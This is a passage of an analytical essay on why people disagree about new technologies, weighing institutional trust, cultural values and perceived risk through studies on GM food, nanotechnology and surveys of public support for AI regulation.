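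Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen (2003), in *The "Trust Gap" Hypothesis*, looked for a similar pattern across countries, using surveys from Europe and the United States. They measured the gap between people's trust in industry and scientists and their trust in environmental and consumer groups. These gaps predicted national support for several uses of biotechnology better than knowledge or education did. This favours Wynne over those who blamed ignorance. But people may trust critics of GM food because they already dislike it, and comparing countries cannot show which came first. Other researchers have used statistical models to address this question.

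### Objections and replies

Focus groups can show which arguments people use, but not how much each one contributes to their verdict. Marris and colleagues accept that their groups could not represent the population statistically and that a moderator inevitably influences the discussion. The findings also call for caution because the research proposal had already listed untrustworthy behaviour in related fields, with BSE as the example, among the factors that might shape opinion, and because the arguments the moderator read out near the end invited comments on regulators and companies. Opinions also became more hostile as the sessions went on. Marris and colleagues put this down to the lack of satisfactory answers to people's questions, but discussing a worry for two hours may itself make people more worried.

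They reply that surveys also involve interpretation, because whoever writes the questions decides in advance what the issue is. A stronger point in their favour is that they found much smaller differences between the five countries than they had expected, so they were not just confirming their expectations. Still, neither point shows how much each factor matters.

Moral opposition is a more serious difficulty for the view. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, found that 64% of American adults in their sample opposed GM food. Of these, 71%, or 45% of the whole sample, agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. A regulator that admits its mistakes or hires more inspectors will not change the mind of someone who means this literally. Disgust at eating GM food also predicted support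 for legal restrictions, even after the researchers controlled for people's views of the risks and benefits.

Defenders of the institutional view can reply that it is easy to agree with a sweeping statement in a survey. If nearly half of ordinary Europeans had been absolutely opposed, PABE's groups should have included many such people, yet few participants rejected GM organisms out of hand. Many called them unnatural, but they said the same of pesticides, and crossing the boundaries between species was not a leading worry even in groups of practising Catholics. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which reports a survey from November 1999, found that Europeans increasingly opposed GM food but still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. So most of them had no blanket objection to altering genes, though they may have had a moral objection to altering food. Americans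 may differ from Europeans, however, and some absolute opponents surely mean what they say, so the institutional view is wrong about them.

In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Fernbach and colleagues (2019) tested people's knowledge of science and genetics and asked how well they thought they understood GM food. They found the pattern described in the title in the United States, France and Germany. Ignorance of basic genetics is also common. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* cites a study in which only 57% of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes.

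Wynne could answer that knowing about the genes in tomatoes does not help anyone work out who will pay if a GM crop does damage. In PABE, groups of people with scientific training raised much the same concerns as everyone else. Participants also tended to admit how little they knew, unlike the extreme opponents in Fernbach's study. But Wynne claims that ignorance does not cause mistrust at all, which looks doubtful for those extreme opponents. Teaching people genetics and then asking for their opinions again would test the claim better than a focus group or a correlation. On the present evidence, the institutional view fits the ambivalent majority better than the most committed opponents.

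### Europe's new rules on gene-edited plants

European legislators have since relaxed the rules for some gene-edited plants. Gene editing makes targeted changes to a plant's DNA, often without adding genes from another species. In December 2025 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, agreed on a law covering such "new genomic techniques". Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for new genomic techniques regulation* reports that Parliament approved it on 17 June 2026 after rejecting amendments that would have reopened the deal.

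Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes the law's two categories of plants. Plants with a limited number of changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could have produced, will count as conventional once authorities verify that they qualify. Plants with more extensive or complex changes will remain under the strict GM rules, which require a risk assessment and an authorisation. The law will apply two years after it enters into force.

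Supporters relied on technical and economic arguments. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, called the techniques "safe, science-based" and said they would make farmers less dependent on pesticides and Europe more competitive. Opponents talked more about institutions. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) notes that large seed companies had long advocated this kind of law, and that campaign groups call it a backdoor deregulation of GM organisms. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) includes among the remaining concerns patents, which affect who profits from a new plant.

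A plant's category depends mostly on what has changed in its DNA. But at Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can never enter the lighter category, even if the change to their DNA is small. Early GM crops had these traits, and PABE participants thought those crops mainly benefited the companies. The exception suggests that legislators also cared about what the plants were for.

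Evidence of safety has not been enough to free older GM crops from strict rules. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, a 2026 review, reports a scientific consensus that GM food now on sale is no riskier to health than conventional food. *Review 606*, from the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, says the industry has still failed to roll back those rules. It links the industry's recent success in loosening the law on newer techniques to Brexit and the rise of the far right. If that is correct, the law changed because political power shifted, and the change is weak evidence that the public came to trust the regulators or the seed companies.

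### What the view predicts for AI

If disputes over AI work the same way, most people who aren't involved in them are likely to be ambivalent and to judge AI one use at a time. They might welcome a system that reads medical scans and object to a similar one that screens job applicants. When they talk about future systems, they are likely to bring up how companies and agencies have behaved before, including in fields unrelated to AI.

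The view also predicts that better safety tests will do little to increase trust in AI companies unless the companies admit what the tests cannot cover. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are a mixed case. The public knows about them, but they could still feed the suspicion, which PABE participants held, that institutions hide information to protect their own interests.

If the view is right, support for a law like the Sanders-Casar bill should depend on who runs the new department, who pays when AI does harm, and what the public gains from the technology, even among people who make the same forecasts. It would be evidence against the view if support hardly varied with any of these but changed sharply after a convincing demonstration of a dangerous capability. That outcome is more likely for AI than for GM food, because some people think advanced AI could cause human extinction,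 a loss large enough to outweigh doubts about the regulator.

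## The view that values shape beliefs about a new technology: nanotechnology

In Wynne's account of the GM dispute, a shopper can accept everything scientists tell her about a gene and still object to the company that put it in her soya. The theory of cultural cognition holds instead that people's values change what they believe the facts to be. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes values as "cognitively prior to facts". If so, two people may disagree about whether an AI model could escape its operators because they have different ideas of a good society, without either realising that this is why.

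The idea goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that people readily see danger in ways of life they disapprove of and overlook it in their own. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, led a group that tried to measure this tendency. His *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes the two scales the group used.

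- The individualist–communitarian scale measures whether people should look after themselves or can expect society to help them and set limits on them. Agreeing that "the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" counts as individualist, and agreeing that society must meet everyone's basic needs counts as communitarian.
- The hierarchical–egalitarian scale measures whether money, authority and duties should follow distinctions such as rank and sex. Agreeing that the country has "gone too far in pushing equal rights" counts as hierarchical, and wanting wealth spread more equally counts as egalitarian.

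Everyone gets a score on both scales, which gives four types. Kahan's example of a hierarchical individualist is the Marlboro Man, a cowboy who resents outside interference but runs his own ranch strictly.

According to Kahan, individualists admire commerce and resist the idea that an industry is dangerous, since that would justify restricting it. Hierarchs resist the idea because it sounds like criticism of the people in charge. Egalitarians blame commerce for inequality and communitarians see it as selfish, so both readily believe that industry does harm. People also risk losing friends and standing if they disagree with their own group about such things, and Kahan thinks this pushes them towards the group's beliefs without their noticing. He calls this identity-protective cognition.

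The scales measure trust in institutions as well as values. One individualist item reads "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money", which is a judgement about how well regulators do their job. Someone who agrees with it is reporting low institutional trust, whatever their values. So when individualism predicts a belief about technology, some of the effect may come from distrust of government.

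### The experiment with balanced information

Nanotechnology, which means making and manipulating materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, suited a test of the theory because hardly anyone already had a position on it. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes an online experiment with 1,862 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 of them read only a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease, and a paragraph on its possible risks, such as materials that might be harmful to breathe in and invisible monitoring devices. All the participants then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether they would be slightly or much greater.

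Among those who read only the description, 81% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before, but 89% gave an opinion. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that 53% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks and 36% thought the opposite.

In the same study, people's feeling about nanotechnology, rated from "very bad" to "very good", had a semi-partial correlation of −0.33 with perceived risk. Squaring this shows that feeling alone accounts for about 11% of the differences between people in perceived risk. For confidence that the government regulates risks effectively, the correlation was about −0.06, which accounts for less than 0.5%. Institutional trust apparently did little to shape first impressions of nanotechnology, which is a problem for anyone who wants to extend Wynne's view to every new technology.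 But the comparison exaggerates the importance of feeling, because asking whether nanotechnology makes people feel good or bad is close to asking whether they think it is good or bad. Trust in government may also have contributed to the feeling.

Kahan and colleagues studied how opinions of nanotechnology would change as people learned more about it. Earlier polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology liked it, and the new survey showed the same pattern. Among those who had heard at least "some" about it, 81% expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. This could mean that learning about nanotechnology leads people to favor it, which *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the version published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, calls the familiarity hypothesis.

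The experiment did not support the idea that learning about nanotechnology makes people view it more favorably. Among people who had heard little or nothing about it, the average rating was 2.51 without the two paragraphs of information and 2.50 with them, on a four-point scale where higher numbers mean more benefit. People who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease, and reading about nanotechnology is very unlikely to be the reason. More likely, people who worry little about technology are more inclined to read about it.

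The overall average also stayed put, but only because different groups moved in opposite directions.

| Group | Description only | With balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
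| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

### How large the division was

These differences are small. Egalitarian communitarians started slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists and ended 0.24 points less favourable, a swing of about a tenth of the scale's width. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach because they test for a difference only in the predicted direction. Even so, the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level, though the split between individualists and communitarians was significant at the usual 5% level.

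Kahan's later account of the same experiment makes the effect look enormous. It reports that 61% of each type saw more benefit than risk without information, and that 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians did after receiving it. But these percentages are a statistical model's predictions, not counts of actual answers. A group can average 2.57 only if at least 28% of its members chose one of the two favourable answers, so the 23% probably describes people with much more pronounced values than the typical egalitarian communitarian in the table.

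The theory predicts that hierarchical values make people dismiss technological risks, but hierarchical communitarians moved towards seeing nanotechnology as risky exactly as far as egalitarian communitarians did. Individualism seems to explain most of the effect, and the individualism scale is the one that includes the item about useless regulations.

The division by race was larger than any of the divisions by values. With information, the score for Black respondents fell from 2.32 to 2.02, while the score for white respondents rose from 2.67 to 2.76. Kahan and colleagues point out that race is correlated with cultural values in the United States, so their theory can accommodate this result. The institutional view can also accommodate it if Black Americans have had worse experiences with the institutions that are supposed to protect them.

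A more basic difficulty is that the question asked for a value judgment rather than a factual belief. Whether benefits "outweigh" risks depends partly on what a person counts as a benefit. An egalitarian might agree with an individualist about everything nanomaterials do, but think that stain-resistant trousers are not worth any risk. The experiment shows that values affect perceived risk, but it does not show whether they affect technical beliefs, and the theory's boldest claim depends on that.

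### Arguments from experts with recognisable values

In the summer of 2007 the same group ran a second experiment with about 1,600 people. Of those asked, 92% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, gave some participants two opposing arguments, one for suspending the development of nanotechnology until researchers knew more about the risks and the other for continuing in the meantime.

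When the arguments were not attributed to anyone, the earlier result was only partly replicated. Individualists and communitarians again moved apart, by 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and the racial division reappeared. Hierarchs and egalitarians moved apart by 0.06 points, which was not significant, and liberals and conservatives, who had diverged in the first experiment, did not diverge.

Braman and colleagues showed another 800 people the same arguments, this time attributed to fictional "policy experts at major universities". Each expert had a photograph and a list of books that made his values obvious. The hierarchical individualist's books included *The War on American Manhood*, and the egalitarian communitarian's included *People Before Profit!* The researchers then varied which expert argued for which position.

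- When an egalitarian expert called for a suspension and a hierarchical one for carrying on, hierarchs and egalitarians in the audience were further apart than when the arguments had no authors.
- When the two experts swapped arguments, the audience swapped too. Egalitarians now thought better of nanotechnology than hierarchs did.
- When hierarchical and egalitarian experts were equally likely to appear on either side, the division between hierarchs and egalitarians practically disappeared.

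Results on the individualist–communitarian scale were similar but weaker. Swapping the experts reduced the division there without turning it round.

Braman and colleagues conclude that people are swayed much more by an expert who shares their values than by an argument that suits those values. This concedes a lot to the view that trust in the source shapes beliefs. If egalitarians needed to believe that industry is dangerous, an egalitarian professor who said otherwise should have annoyed them, but they mostly took his word for it. The experiment probably exaggerates how much people rely on an expert's values in ordinary life, since its experts had similar credentials and differed in little besides their values, and few real scientists make their political opinions so clear.

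A third experiment, summarised by Kahan and Rejeski, varied which uses of nanotechnology people had in mind. Mentioning consumer goods made individualists more favourable and egalitarians and communitarians less so, while mentioning the monitoring of pollution did the opposite. Mentioning companies that make money by cleaning up the environment didn't bring the groups' views closer together, although the researchers had hoped it would appeal to everybody. Mentioning that nanotechnology could deal with arsenic in groundwater or biological attacks made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier.

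### Motives or trusted sources?

In 2019 the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised an objection that applies to this whole line of research. They argued that the results look the same whether people reason towards the conclusion they want or try to find the truth but trust different sources.

The experiment with the professors fits both descriptions. An individualist who follows the individualist professor may be protecting her standing among people like herself. Or she may be relying on source trust, because she thinks someone who shares her outlook is less likely to mislead her. Braman and colleagues mention both possibilities but cannot distinguish between them with their data.

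The experiment with balanced information is a harder case for Druckman and McGrath, because the paragraphs named no source. Kahan adds that most participants had no earlier opinion of nanotechnology to defend. But they did have opinions about technology in general. The paragraph on risks began with the caveat that research was not yet conclusive. Someone who has found products in shops mostly safe will find this fairly reassuring, while someone who remembers asbestos will read it as a warning. Both may be reasoning well, like Jern's chess spectators.

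Kahan's best evidence that motives shape beliefs about risk comes from a survey of 1,800 Americans. White men worry less about environmental dangers than women and minorities do, and Kahan's group traced the whole difference to hierarchical white men. Kahan argues that these men get their status from running industry and government, so they lose most if industry turns out to be harmful. Hierarchical women, he argues, have less to lose because their status in such communities comes mainly from the home, and they were less dismissive of the dangers. If beliefs depended only on which sources people trust, a hierarchical husband and wife would probably think much alike. The argument is clever but inconclusive, because the survey did not randomly assign people's sex or values, and husbands and wives may not trust the same sources.

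Even evidence that people think less of an expert once they hear his conclusion would not settle the matter. If a stranger tells me that the Moon is hollow, I am right to doubt his expertise. A better test would change what people want to be true while keeping the evidence and its source the same.

### Solution aversion

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, came close to such a test. They suspected that many Republicans doubted climate science because the usual remedies bothered them more than the warming itself. In their experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology.

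Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said when the remedy was regulation, and 55% did when it was the free market. Democrats gave the same answers either way. Unlike the question about nanotechnology, this one measured a belief about the facts, because it was about how many degrees temperatures would rise.

Liberals did something similar in an experiment about violent break-ins. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to conservatives or to the subject of climate.

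The three experiments were small, with 120 to 188 people each, and Campbell and Kay themselves called for larger samples. If half of the largest sample had been Republicans, each of the two percentages would be based on about 47 people, and the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 15 to 50 points. The 33-point figure suggests that the remedy matters but is too imprecise to show how much.

Trust in the source could also have affected the result, because a reader who sees a temperature forecast followed by a call for a carbon tax may suspect that a supporter of the tax chose the forecast.

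A similar experiment would work for AI. Everyone would first read, from a source unconnected with any remedy, that AI could automate AI research within three years. Half would then read that the remedy is a new department like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, and the other half that developers would have to buy insurance against disasters. If people who dislike big government thought the forecast less likely after reading about the department than after reading about the insurance, they would be letting the remedy change their forecast, as B did.

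Values other than support for free markets can also make people sceptical of danger. An egalitarian who hears that AI is too dangerous for anyone except a few licensed companies to build might decide that those companies invented the danger. She could be right that they want to keep out competitors. That would be a reason to discount what the companies report, but not a test that an independent laboratory has repeated.

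### Cultural values and attitudes to AI

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) used Kahan's values to study attitudes toward AI. In April and May 2021, about a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students, most of them working in technology, who had just finished a master's-level course in AI. Besides individualism and egalitarianism, they measured general dislike of risk and what they call techno-scepticism.

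Age, income, politics and other personal details, together with how much people expected AI to benefit them and society, explained about 8% of the differences in support for government regulation. Adding the four values raised this to 20%, and removing expected benefit then lowered it only to 19%. How much people expected AI to help therefore had little to do with whether they wanted the government to regulate it, although it had a lot to do with whether they wanted anyone to use it.

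The students' answers suggest the same conclusion. They expected much more personal benefit from AI than the public did, by about one point on a five-point scale, but their support for government regulation differed from the public's by only 0.02 points. They were somewhat more supportive than the public of "careful management" of AI, a phrase that doesn't specify who would manage it.

However, techno-scepticism is only partly a value. People scored high on it if they agreed that new technologies are more about profit than about improving lives, which is a view of companies' motives, or that technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable", which is close to an opinion of AI itself. Some of the rise from 8% to 20% could come from institutional trust, and some from people giving the same opinion twice.

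Individualists were more favourable to AI, as the theory predicts. Surprisingly, so were egalitarians, who usually distrust new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. If so, stories about biased algorithms and a few very rich AI companies could have changed their minds since.

Kahan has an answer to such reversals. When critics, including Mary Douglas, complained that his scales felt distinctly American, he replied that what a danger means to people depends on their history, so the theory does not have to predict which dangers will divide them. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The theory predicted which way each group's views on nanotechnology would shift before anyone had tested it, and was mostly right. Explaining egalitarians' views on AI after the fact supports the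 theory much less than predicting them would have.

Older and more conservative respondents expected less benefit from AI and were less willing to see people use it, but they were also less willing to have the government regulate it. If their view of regulation depended only on their view of the technology, we would expect them to want more regulation. Distrust of government would explain this combination, but so would a belief that government should do less even when it is competent.

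None of the survey's main questions were about what AI would be able to do, so the survey cannot show whether individualists and communitarians disagree about AI's future capabilities or only about who should control it.

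## The view that people respond to the risk they see: surveys on AI regulation

The simplest explanation for disagreement over AI regulation is that some people think AI is more dangerous than others do. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) argue for a version of this view, in which people's preferences about AI rules depend mainly on how risky and unpredictable they find the technology and how much they expect it to affect them, and much less on their politics. They compare AI with nuclear power, where public opinion has responded strongly to perceived risks and major events, and they expect opinions on AI to shift as people experience its effects.

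If they are right, a law like the Sanders-Casar bill should gain support whenever AI looks more dangerous, no matter who would enforce it. In the earlier formula's terms, people would respond to the chance and size of a disaster and pay little attention to how well the regulator would do its job (h1) or how it might abuse its powers (K).

### Support for regulation in seven countries

In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.3, and the national averages ran from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

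Lundgren and Tallberg then compared different kinds of people, adjusting for country, age, education and other characteristics. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. Those who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, such as which of several companies works on it, scored 0.26 points higher than everyone else. People with high confidence in their national government scored only 0.12 points higher than people with low confidence, a difference small enough to be chance. Confidence in technology companies and left–right ideology made no reliable difference either. (The ideology questions covered income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, so Kahan's cultural values might still have predicted something.)

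Perceived risk therefore predicted support for regulation better than trust did, but still weakly. Being over 65, having a university education and having a high income each made about as much difference as seeing AI as a risk. Without any adjustment, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.11 with support, which accounts for about 1% of the differences between people, and trust in government had a correlation of 0.06. Support correlated more strongly with wanting one's country to cooperate on global problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty (0.23), but both questions used the same agree–disagree scale, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this part of the analysis in advance, and they label it exploratory.

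Support for regulation did not rise steadily with perceived risk, either. People who called AI neither an opportunity nor a risk supported regulation less than the optimists did, perhaps because people without strong views choose the middle of every scale. Many optimists evidently want AI regulated too.

### Choosing between two rules

The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They picked one proposal from each pair and rated both. For example, one proposal might aim to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, with technology firms writing the rules for a single country, while the other might aim to strengthen innovation, with governments writing the rules for many countries together.

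A computer assigned the features at random, so proposals aimed at safety and proposals aimed at innovation were alike on average in every other way. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore have come from the aim. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs. The figures imply that when the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

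Who wrote the rules mattered much less. Respondents preferred government rules to rules from technology firms by only 3 points, and international rules to national ones by the same margin. This is some evidence against the institutional view, which predicts that people care a great deal about who is in charge. But a small average can hide strong preferences that cancel out. Chinese respondents preferred government rules by 10 points, while Brazilians preferred rules from firms by 3. Preferences could also cancel out within a country. If half the people insisted on government rules and the other half on company rules, the average would be zero even though everybody cared.

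A harder test for the institutional view is whether people value a promise of safety less when it comes from an institution they distrust. The preference for safety was only about one point weaker when firms wrote the rules than when governments did, which could be chance. But respondents generally trusted technology companies more than their governments, so for many of them the firms were the more trusted rule-makers. A better test would compare each person's choices when the rules come from an institution they trust and when they come from one they distrust.

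The experiment also does not show why people prefer safety. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, but nobody can assign those opinions at random. The three topics were all existing uses of AI, so people were not choosing how to regulate a hypothetical capability.

### Wanting regulation and choosing a regulator

Trust in institutions did predict who people wanted to regulate AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government rules to company rules. People with more confidence in the United Nations leaned slightly more towards international rules. Those who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government rules, but still slightly preferred them to company rules. These comparisons were exploratory too.

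Surveys by the Pew Research Center (2025) show the same pattern for the European Union. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted it to do so, compared with 61% on the right. Part of this is unsurprising, because someone who dislikes the EU is likely to say it does most things badly.

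People can therefore want regulation because AI frightens them, and then choose a regulator based on whom they trust. The statement that AI "requires regulation" doesn't name a regulator, so respondents can each imagine one they approve of. That alone would make trust in government a poor predictor of their answers. A real bill has to name a regulator, and an American who strongly agrees that AI requires regulation may still vote against giving the power to Sanders's new department. That person would still be counted as a supporter under Lundgren and Tallberg's question.

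### An American survey on slowing and banning AI

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that trust in government did predict support for regulation. They analysed 1,099 American adults' answers to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran from May to July 2023 and covered much tougher policies. Three questions were about slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation, and three were about banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and sentience in robots or AI.

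Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging answers to four questions about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. The table gives each factor's plain correlation with support and its coefficients in two statistical models. A coefficient of 0.49 means that when the factor rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread), support rises by 0.49 standard deviations among people who are alike on everything else in the model. Both models also adjust for age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI.

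| Factor | Slowing AI: correlation | Slowing AI: model without risk | Slowing AI: model with risk | Bans: correlation | Bans: model without risk | Bans: model with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | – | 0.49 | 0.64 | – | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
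| Trust in AI technology | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.39 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk has by far the largest coefficients, as Lundgren and Tallberg would expect. The model that includes it accounts for 46% of the differences in people's views on each policy, while the model without it accounts for 28% on slowing and 20% on bans. The coefficients for trust, however, are easy to misread.

### Why trust in government seems to matter only sometimes

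Trust in government has almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05), but its coefficient is 0.23 when the model also includes trust in companies and in AI. Statisticians call this suppression. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (correlation 0.50), and people who trust the companies see less need to slow them down. Someone who trusts both has one reason to support slowing AI and another to oppose it, and the two effects nearly cancel out across the sample.

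The correlations are enough to show how this works. With only two factors in a model, the coefficient for trust in government is

(−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 / 0.75, or about 0.21

The coefficient of 0.21 for trust in government is close to the 0.23 that Bullock and colleagues found with more factors. Trust in companies has a coefficient of −0.51 in the same small model. The original correlation equals the government coefficient plus the company coefficient multiplied by the 0.50 correlation between the two kinds of trust, so 0.21 + 0.50 × (−0.51) gives about −0.05.

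Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The correlation shows that people who trust the government are no more likely to sign a petition for slowing AI, which is useful for a campaigner to know. The coefficient compares people who trust the companies equally, and shows that those with more faith in the regulator are more supportive. It is more relevant to whether trust in institutions lies behind these debates, though it does not prove that trust causes support.

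The result also depends on how the survey measures trust. Bullock and colleagues averaged three answers, two of which were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which reflects confidence in their ability but says little about their willingness. When the researchers used only the question that asked directly about trust in governments, the correlation with support for slowing AI was −0.28 and the coefficient in the full model was 0.08. The coefficient was half what it had been with all three answers, and the correlation was much more clearly negative. Americans in this survey may have cared more about whether the government could make companies obey than about whether they trusted it.

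### Does trust in companies work through perceived risk?

Perceived risk raises a different problem for trust in companies. When it is added to the model of support for slowing AI, the coefficient for company trust shrinks by about half, from −0.27 to −0.14. This could have two explanations.

One possibility is that trust in companies works partly through perceived risk, which statisticians call mediation. A person who trusts OpenAI to be careful thinks AI is less dangerous, so she sees less reason to slow it down. In that case, the full effect of trust is −0.27, and the estimate that controls for perceived risk leaves out half of it.

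The other possibility is that half of the apparent effect was not due to trust. Someone who is afraid of AI for other reasons, such as a film or a lost job, may come to distrust the companies that make it and also want to slow it down. Her fear would then explain both, and −0.14 would be closer to the true effect of trust.

The coefficients imply that, among people who are otherwise alike, one standard deviation more trust in companies goes with about 0.27 standard deviations less perceived risk. Multiplying that by the coefficient for perceived risk (0.49) gives 0.13, the amount by which the coefficient for company trust shrank. The calculation is the same whether trust reduces perceived risk or perceived risk reduces trust, so more precise figures couldn't settle which it is. For bans, the coefficient for company trust goes from −0.11 to slightly above zero once perceived risk is included,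 so either the whole effect of trust runs through perceived risk or trust has no effect.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly through its effect on perceived risk, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish causation. The link between trust and perceived risk does seem to be common. Across the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, the correlation between confidence in technology companies and seeing AI as a risk was −0.37, close to the −0.39 in the American survey. However, *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), which uses a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, argues that trust in AI does not necessarily make people less aware of its risks. If the same is true of trust in companies, that trust cannot matter much through its effect on perceived risk in China.

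Perceived risk can already include trust. When it does, a model that contains both attributes part of trust's effect to perceived risk, which complicates any comparison of how much each matters.

### A German survey on legal requirements

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, tried to map how opinions about AI depend on one another. They used a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. A computer built a Bayesian network from the answers, which is a diagram whose arrows connect answers that help to predict each other. The researchers ruled out some arrows beforehand. For example, they allowed voting intention to influence opinions of AI, but not the reverse.

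In the resulting network, the fear that AI will become uncontrollable influences opinions of the EU's planned rules, which in turn influence support for legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi and colleagues calculate that the fear explains 87.7% of the variation in opinions of the EU's rules, and that those opinions explain 32.9% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Voting intention explains another 13.4% of the variation in support, but the fear itself explains only 0.4%.

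The probabilities in the study show why fear of uncontrollable AI has little effect on support for legal requirements, even though it is strongly linked to views of the EU's rules. Among people who strongly feared uncontrollable AI, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected the fear. But support for legal requirements was almost the same among people who thought the rules were not strict enough (93%) and those who thought they were appropriate (92%). It was clearly lower only among those who thought the rules were too strict (73%). Fear mostly moves people between the first two groups, so combining these figures gives support of about 91% among the most fearful people and 88% among the least fearful.

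The larger percentages are also somewhat doubtful. If support ranges from 73% to 93% depending on what people think of the EU's rules, and few people think the rules are too strict, those opinions account for less than 5% of the variation in actual yes-or-no answers. The 32.9% is probably a share of the variation in the network's predictions, which is much smaller.

The German results do not clearly show whether support for AI regulation depends on perceived risk or on trust in institutions. Whether someone saw AI as a risk or an opportunity explained practically none of the variation in support, but 90% of people wanted legal requirements, so there was little disagreement to explain. The survey had no question about trust in institutions. Cremaschi and colleagues interpret opinions of the EU's rules as judgements of how well institutions perform, but a person may call the rules too weak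 because she distrusts the EU or because she is frightened of AI. Only 23% had heard of the rules, so most people were judging something new to them.

### Why the surveys disagree

The three studies asked about different things, and this probably explains most of the differences between their results.

| Study | Question about danger | Question about trust in government | Policy | Link between perceived risk and support |
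|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Is AI an opportunity or a risk to society? | Confidence in the national government | AI "requires regulation" | Weak |
| Bullock and colleagues | Will AI cause extinction or harm people? | Trust in governments on AI, and their power to regulate it | Slowing AI, or banning advanced AI | Strong |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | Is AI a risk or an opportunity? Will it become uncontrollable? | None | Legal requirements for AI | Almost none |

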